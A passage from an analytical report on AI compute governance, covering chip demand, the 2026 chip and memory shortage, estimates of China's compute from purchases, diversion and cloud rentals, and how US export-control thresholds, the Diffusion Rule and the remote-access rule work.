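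So far, demand for computing power has risen. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and CNAS finds that growing use of AI has more than offset gains in efficiency. Rental prices for older chips have also risen. IAPS cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Developers used such savings to train larger models or offer the same capabilities to more people.

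This record does not prove that e is above 1, because AI improved while its price fell. Many companies that bought nothing in 2023 were waiting for a model that worked, and a lower price for the existing models would not have persuaded them. If models stopped improving, later price cuts might bring in fewer new customers than past cuts appear to have.

Efficiency would reduce demand for chips in a few other circumstances. Some jobs have a fixed size. A tax office needs to read each return only once, however little each reading costs. Larger training runs might also stop producing better models, and developers would then have no reason to spend their savings on them. If AI companies kept the savings as profit, prices wouldn't fall and customers would have no new reason to buy more. And if investors stopped covering the companies' losses, prices might rise while the technology was still improving.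 None of these had happened across the industry by late 2026, but an official planning ten years ahead can't rule them out.

IAPS also responds to John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued in 2025 that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to invent efficient methods and would leave them stronger once they had good chips too. IAPS accepts that restrictions encouraged the work on efficiency, but answers that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and universities would be making the breakthroughs. This answer is convincing about the present but less so about Villasenor's prediction, which concerns a later time when China has both efficient methods and good chips.

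### Dangerous uses that need little compute

A resource can be important to AI in general and still be a poor guide to which AI systems are dangerous. Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy has confused the two. Officials worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and military use. These risks are hard to measure, so officials wrote rules about chips and operations, which are easy to count, and eventually the count became the goal. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, cited harmful uses as its reason for acting but set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

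Their best examples are small military systems. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards that are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers have also described Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin built to train a program to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Denying an opponent a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips would not stop either kind of project.

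Gupta and Reddie's other evidence is weaker. They note that Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. But DeepSeek used the H800, a fast chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. The US banned its export to China the following year. The case may show that the limits were too loose rather than that compute did not matter.

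Anthropic has reached a similar view of the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use 10²⁶ operations to identify the models that need the most oversight. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that this threshold alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

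Gupta and Reddie would replace the count with regularly updated tests of what systems can do, and would judge those systems on their data and algorithms as well as their compute. Such tests would suit a regulator deciding about a finished model better than an export official deciding about a chip, because the official has no model to test. For the official, the critique mainly implies that refusing an export can achieve less. A refusal may hold back a rival's largest models and limit how many people can use them, but it will do little to stop a drone that recognises tanks.

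### Leading at the frontier or spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the test for strategic assets, questions how much a country gains from leading in the best AI models. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries have pulled ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by dominating the newest one. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States adopted machine production more widely and had more engineers who could put it to use. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American companies used computers more widely across the economy.

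Falling prices support this argument. If an ability costs one-thirteenth as much after a year, a country that waits can buy last year's best model cheaply, and may gain more by helping its hospitals and factories use it than by paying to be first. Little public money has gone toward such wider use. CNAS notes that Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute, in a year when the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion.

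The main reply is that AI may differ from machine tools because it can help improve itself. If the leader's models speed up its own research, a lead of a few months could grow, and the follower would never be able to buy cheaply what the leader had just finished with. Kaplan takes this possibility seriously, writing that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Tadepalli's analysis is also relevant. If research at Anthropic sped up largely because the company bought more chips, a country with plenty of chips could keep its lead longer than one that relied on clever software alone.

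Compute is important on both views, but in different forms. A country that wants to lead needs huge clusters of the newest chips in a few places, while one that wants its whole economy to use AI needs a great deal of ordinary capacity for running models, much of which older chips can provide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A policy aimed only at the leading laboratories therefore leaves out most of the chips.

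### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the usual obstacle to building more AI capacity was electricity for the data centres. CNAS found that by May 2026 the obstacle had become the supply of chips. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year they were running at or above 100%, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

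AI companies had grown by outbidding phone makers for space in existing chip factories. That worked while AI took a small share of the output, but production of AI compute was more than tripling each year, by CNAS's figures, and there was soon too little capacity left to take over. A new factory takes two to four years to build, largely because of the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

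TSMC and the memory makers could have started expanding earlier, but they had reasons to be careful. During the pandemic, customers afraid of running out ordered the same chips from several suppliers. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders, then lost money when the duplicates disappeared. TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the AI demand was real. TSMC also keeps some capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

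The shortage is worse for memory than for processors. High-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each additional stack made for an AI chip means a larger reduction in the memory available for phones and laptops. Each new generation of AI chip also uses more of it. Some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new servers.

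Packaging, by contrast, has become less of a bottleneck. It was the tightest step in 2023, but TSMC has expanded capacity a great deal since. Analysts still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of these chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is just over three million a year, which suggests the lower forecast is about right. The quarterly increase also shows how fast output can grow once a bottleneck loosens.

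Electricity remains the main limit for some companies. Microsoft named energy as its chief concern in late 2025, whereas OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that chips had become a bigger limit than energy. The two limits also affect each other. A company that doubts it can get electricity orders fewer chips, which gives the chipmaker less reason to build another factory.

Much of this account comes from executives whose companies profit when customers fear missing out, and CNAS uses it to argue against selling chips to China. The data on factory utilisation and memory prices are better evidence, and they also point to a shortage. Chips ran short because demand grew even faster than supply, which has itself been growing very fast by the standards of any other industry. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power.

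### Which shortages new factories will end

TSMC's Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The company is spending $165 billion in Arizona, where one factory is producing and five more are planned. But customers have booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and reserved all the capacity of the fourth Arizona factory, which is not yet under construction. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

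In past memory shortages, high prices led manufacturers to build factories, which opened together a few years later and caused prices to collapse. More than 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, and bankruptcies have left three main ones. The present shortage could end the same way, especially if some of today's orders are duplicates. If a government subsidises a factory because of high prices in 2026, the factory may open in 2029 during a glut.

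Few companies can build new factories, and that will not change quickly, so another shortage is likely whenever demand jumps, even if the current one ends on schedule. Memory makers have also almost stopped finding ways to fit more data onto the same area of silicon, so they now need more factories for growth that once came from better designs. Building those factories only partly solves the problem. These are reasons to expect repeated shortages of compute, with gluts in between, rather than constant scarcity.

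The difference matters for export policy. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, and this is largely true while TSMC's lines are full. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved production capacity to newer chips that American companies had ordered. Once factories have spare capacity, an order from China would mostly add to total output and take few chips from other buyers. The case for refusing it would then have to depend on what the buyer might do with the chips.

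## Checking whether access to computing power can be denied

So few companies make the essential parts of AI chips that a government could plausibly cut off foreign customers. Whether this would deny those customers computing power is less certain, and the best evidence comes from China. Despite the American controls, Chinese companies had access to computing power equal to almost three million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025, according to one careful estimate.

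### How few suppliers there are

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated guide. The TSMC figure depends on how "advanced" is defined. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron remain the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, though the Chinese company CXMT has begun to produce it too.

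Chipmaking equipment as a whole is less concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites industry figures showing that the United States contributed 41% of the value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan 24% each. Washington therefore needs the Netherlands and Japan to block the same sales it does.

Comparing chip designers requires a common unit because one chip can do many times the work of another. Analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiply by the quantity of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked* uses this unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

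| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

For the same quarter, the American Action Forum reports similar shares for Nvidia and Google but 11% for Amazon, more than double the figure here. The Forum may be counting all capacity built up by then, whereas Voronoi counts one quarter's shipments. Amazon also discloses little, and Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Amazon than for any other designer.

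### Which countries have the chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records give a fair idea of where they go next. Using those records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because many of its chips are weak.

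Chip counts can mislead because chips differ in computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one. But 1.9 million of China's processors were expected to be H20s or similar models. An H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of an H100, so those 1.9 million chips would equal fewer than 300,000 H100s.

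CSIS considers national totals the wrong measure, because a country needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to train a leading model. It thought China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 processors. Later evidence is less favourable to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese laboratories may have larger clusters that outsiders have not found, or may rent them abroad.

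### Watching customers and shutting them out

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states can exploit global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

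To deny access to computing power, a state needs legal authority over the hub and officials able to use it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the positions that 47 countries hold in the AI supply chain and warn that hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself give a government control. Swiss companies hold nine of these positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, mostly foreign-owned. The United States has little advanced chip production of its own, and much of its influence over TSMC and ASML comes from their use of American technology.

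Chips also differ from bank messages in that Nvidia may lose track of a chip after delivering it, while every payment message goes through SWIFT. Rented computing power is closer to Farrell and Newman's model, because the customer has to return to the hub for every calculation. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States gained by letting Chinese laboratories rent chips outside China, because American companies earned the profits and Washington could monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost at once.

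The US government does not seem to have monitored Chinese use of American cloud computing very closely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would reveal how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and calls for a law requiring them to tell the government. The November 2026 rule on remote access now prioritizes cutting off access over monitoring it, but a laboratory that loses its rented chips also stops leaving records with an American company.

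China has hubs of its own. It has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Threatening the United States has worked at least once. The US administration shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of restricted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

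### Four properties that make compute easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for using compute as a point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties.

A large training run is detectable because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic when operators had no reason to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who disguise their work, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

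A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Nvidia can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. But chips become less excludable after the sale, since a seller cannot easily take back a chip that is already running in another country.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and operations, but the count may not reflect how useful a chip is. The H20, for example, has slow arithmetic but fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Yet when chips are counted in H100-equivalents, it counts as less than a sixth of an H100.

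Concentration, the fourth property, may not last, and Ansari warns that governments have limited time to use it. Meters built into chips could record how much computation the chips perform, but chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and they would take another four years to become common. By then, more countries may make their own chips.

### Where China's computing power comes from

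The four properties make control possible in principle. One way to see how far it has worked is to add up what Chinese companies have obtained anyway, as ChinaTalk did in 2026. In its results below, the ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except for rented chips, where it gives only a range.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
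| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Diversion | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, its share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure from customs records. A companion ChinaTalk analysis started from the work that Chinese AI companies do and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately, but the second admits to a good deal of guessing, so the close match is probably partly luck.

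Diverted and rented chips make up just over half of the total, though Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts them at almost half. The United States had made the best chips hard to buy, but its controls did not prohibit most of the renting at the time, so the chips were still fairly easy to use.

**Legal purchases** are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of the 460,000 comes from about 1.5 million H20s. But ChinaTalk counts about 237,000 H800s and similar A800s, whereas CSIS counts 790,000. Legal sales have added little since. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, nearly a year after Washington agreed to allow the sales.

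US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI puts that year's output at 800,000 and expects 1.5 million in 2026, in line with what Huawei reportedly plans to ship. The 2025 estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Huawei had stockpiled foreign components, and its leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so an estimate of what Chinese factories can make would be much lower than a count of what Huawei assembled.

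Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate of Huawei's chip production on the supply of memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 depend mostly on old Samsung stock, 80,000 on smuggled memory and 240,000 on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Together they equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, puts Huawei's figure at only 1–2%, partly because it compares Huawei with all American production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 alone nearly equals the total in ChinaTalk's row for Chinese production up to then.

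No one can count diverted chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk ran a simulation for 2025 and raised its median estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case, in which US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro.

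Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the amount of diverted computing power in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations, which covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had allegedly been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false reports and undetected cases raised this to a median of 530,000. The second, based on estimates of the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles, gave 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure largely because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were newer models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

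Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI places between 10% and 80%. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Much of the evidence also comes from one disputed case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for about 111,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, because Nvidia could not at first find some 50,000 of its chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

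The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The firm tracks where manufacturers send chips and compares this with the data centres it can find, which are too few to hold them all. It also cites trade statistics in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Some of this gap is harmless, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine on some routes are better evidence, since ordinary servers cost far less.

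Comparing this figure with the others requires converting gigawatts into H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it would supply about 1.1 million H100s, or newer chips with the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s. If it covers only the chips, both numbers double. SemiAnalysis wrote eleven months after the period that Epoch AI covers, which may explain part of the difference. The rest depends on private data that outsiders cannot check.

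To estimate how many chips Chinese companies rent, ChinaTalk started with the data centres they are known to use abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for those it could not find. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* provides a rough ceiling, estimating that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent by customers of any nationality.

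ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over such a long distance causes delays. A reader replied that distance should not prevent training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader has a point about distance, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data within the same building.

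A better test of denial is now under way. Cloud providers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain licences or cut off the customers the new rule covers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If rented chips really make up more than a third of China's supply and Chinese models keep pace without them, the case for denial will look much weaker.

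### Does China feel the shortage?

Feith notes that leaders of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to chips as a major constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reaches the same conclusion, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. But American companies were short of chips in 2026 too, so the Chinese companies' complaints do not prove that export controls caused their shortage.

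Prices are more useful because they show how much more Chinese buyers pay than everyone else. Epoch AI reports that diverted chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a heavy surcharge that many companies have evidently paid. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, and that both legal chips and foreign rentals were running short. So the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but public American models are still only months ahead of Chinese ones.

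### Whether denial buys time or speeds up substitutes

Critics of the controls argue that a ban gives a foreign competitor customers it could not have won by itself, and some evidence supports this. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei became the country's leading source of AI computing power after tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found developers starting to train some models on Chinese chips and linked the controls to faster domestic production.

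None of this shows how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. A company can also become the market leader because its rival has left. Feith, who wants stricter controls, points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without any comparable American ban. These cases suggest that Beijing would have backed Huawei anyway, but they don't show whether a ban speeds up the effort.

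The argument that denial buys time depends on Huawei's limited capacity. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, losing Nvidia as a competitor cannot increase its output this year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects Huawei's production to fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, and concludes that American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Three million is 75 times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have arrived.

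This argument treats capacity as fixed, but guaranteed customers give Huawei and its suppliers money and a reason to build factories, which would increase output only years later. Such forecasts also call for caution because, according to CSIS, the Chinese foundry SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible.

Both effects can occur at once, because the United States restricts more than finished chips. Refusing to sell China H200s increases demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell it lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC has enough capacity to make Huawei's processors in very large numbers, so memory now limits production more than SMIC's capacity does. A government that refused China the chips but sold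 it the equipment would increase demand for Huawei's products and help Huawei meet it.

The choice of measure also affects whether Huawei seems to be gaining on Nvidia. By number of chips, Huawei's output rises from 18% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 25% in 2026, on Epoch AI's figures. By computing power, it was about 4.5% of Nvidia's in the last quarter of 2025 and is just under 4% for 2026. The two computing power figures come from slightly different conversions, so the decline may not be real, but they show no sign of Huawei catching up.

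The next two years should test the two claims better than the last four have. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory in 2026, after which its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. If Huawei does much better than that with Chinese parts, denial will have delayed China less than its supporters expected. Blaming the controls for the improvement would also require evidence that Chinese investment rose faster in the restricted products than in similar unrestricted ones. A large legal shipment of American chips would provide another test. If Huawei's chips then went unsold, the shipment would be replacing them, as the critics predict, but if Huawei still sold everything it made, the shipment would have added to China's computing power.

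The Cold War is a rough guide to what success would look like. The American Action Forum notes that the Western allies' joint controls delayed the Soviet bloc in acquiring technology but did not stop it. Officials who refuse a licence should therefore be able to say how many years the refusal is likely to gain and what their country will do with that time.

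## Export licences and the duty to know the customer

Restricting computing power requires a rule that a sales manager can follow. The rule must define what needs a licence, how powerful the item has to be, which buyers it covers and who checks them. The United States has written such rules in several ways since 2022, and chip designers and their customers soon found gaps in the early versions.

Washington can restrict chipmaking equipment, finished chips or rented computing capacity, and American rules now cover parts of all three. Refusing equipment affects every chip a factory might have made with it, but takes years to make much difference. Finished chips are easy to count but hard to follow after delivery. Rented capacity is easy to cut off, but someone first has to find out who the customer is and sometimes what the customer is computing.

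### How officials rate a chip

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 processes 16-bit numbers half as fast as 8-bit ones, but each number is twice as long, so the rating is the same. The rules exclude a common marketing figure, which is twice as high because it assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

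The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for requiring a licence at a performance rating of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Some weaker chips also need a licence, starting at 2,400, or at 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

A chip above the threshold may still reach China. Under the January 2026 rule, officials consider licence applications case by case if the chip is rated below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is rated at about 20,919, which is 0.4% below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security names both chips as examples, so officials appear to have chosen the products before setting the limits. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, well over the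 limit.

### How Nvidia designed the H20

When a licensing threshold is published, chip designers know exactly how powerful a product can be without needing a licence. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed one only if it had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing performance of its A100 and H100, slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the rule for relying on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. The rule's drafters also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips.

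The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that TPP.

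Neither number measured memory. Nvidia gave the H20, which it had weakened for China, memory that moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the 3,350 of the H100, which it was forbidden to sell there. This matters a great deal for running a finished model, because the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory to write each fragment of an answer. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can write at most 57 fragments a second for one user, and an H100 at most 48.

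The US government closed the gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. The 2026 rule therefore includes a memory limit. A vaguer standard, such as "useful for advanced AI", would be harder to design around, but exporters could not tell in advance whether a product met it.

### Limits on whole countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to limit how much computing power most countries could buy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes would almost certainly be refused, and nearly all other countries were in between. The middle tier included Yemen, but also India, Israel, Switzerland, and Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO.

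Each middle-tier country could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, or about 790 million TPP. An individual buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,699 H100s) without a licence, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). These orders did not count towards the national limit.

The rule was meant to leave fewer spare chips in the world that might reach China, so that officials would not have to police every shipment. It was also meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. CSIS calculates that a limit of 50,000 H100s would have allowed only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. Both provide the same computing power, but a country whose computing power is capped falls behind as everyone else's grows.

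Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they met 19 requirements, kept at least half their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company from the middle tier could apply for a larger national allowance, but four US government departments had to review the application. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis expected total chip shipments to hold up reasonably well, with more of them going to the big American companies and fewer to local operators in places such as Malaysia and India. The rule would have helped some American companies against foreign competitors, regardless of its effect on China.

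The government never enforced the limits, so nobody can say whether they would have reduced smuggling. Their withdrawal also left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule moved much of this requirement into its own worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. BIS confirmed only on May 31, 2026 that the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Crowell advises exporters to trace each customer's owners up to the ultimate parent company.

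### Judging each sale

Besides the limits on volume and factory capacity described earlier, the January 2026 rule for the H200 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment and confirm what the chips can do. This deals with the old problem of understated specifications. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must give the US government a list of any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia or six other places.

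The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that each would take 29.7 minutes to submit. That is hardly enough time to find out who owns a data centre and who will log in to it, though it may be enough to fill in the form.

Under the rule, an application from Alibaba for H200s in Hangzhou can be considered on its merits, but an application for its data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of refusal, even though American officials could probably inspect the Singapore site more easily. The easier terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States, where the laboratories can test them and Washington can collect a charge on the sale.

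Case-by-case review lets officials respond to factors a threshold can't measure, such as a buyer's links to the army. But neither side can plan, because a Chinese company cannot design a data centre around chips that may never arrive, and Nvidia cannot know how many to make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy for creating ambiguity and for giving China chips it would not otherwise have. The second criticism is weak so far, since only about 40,000 H200s are thought to have reached China.

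### Following the chip into the data centre

While officials argued over shipments to China, Chinese companies could rent the same chips outside China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. In March 2026, TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was adding Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner.

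The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). After the House vote, the bill still needed the approval of the Senate and the president. The November 2026 rule rests instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the bureau had to regulate rented computing power by controlling the chips themselves.

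The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The table shows how few chips it takes to exceed that threshold.

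| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 201 |

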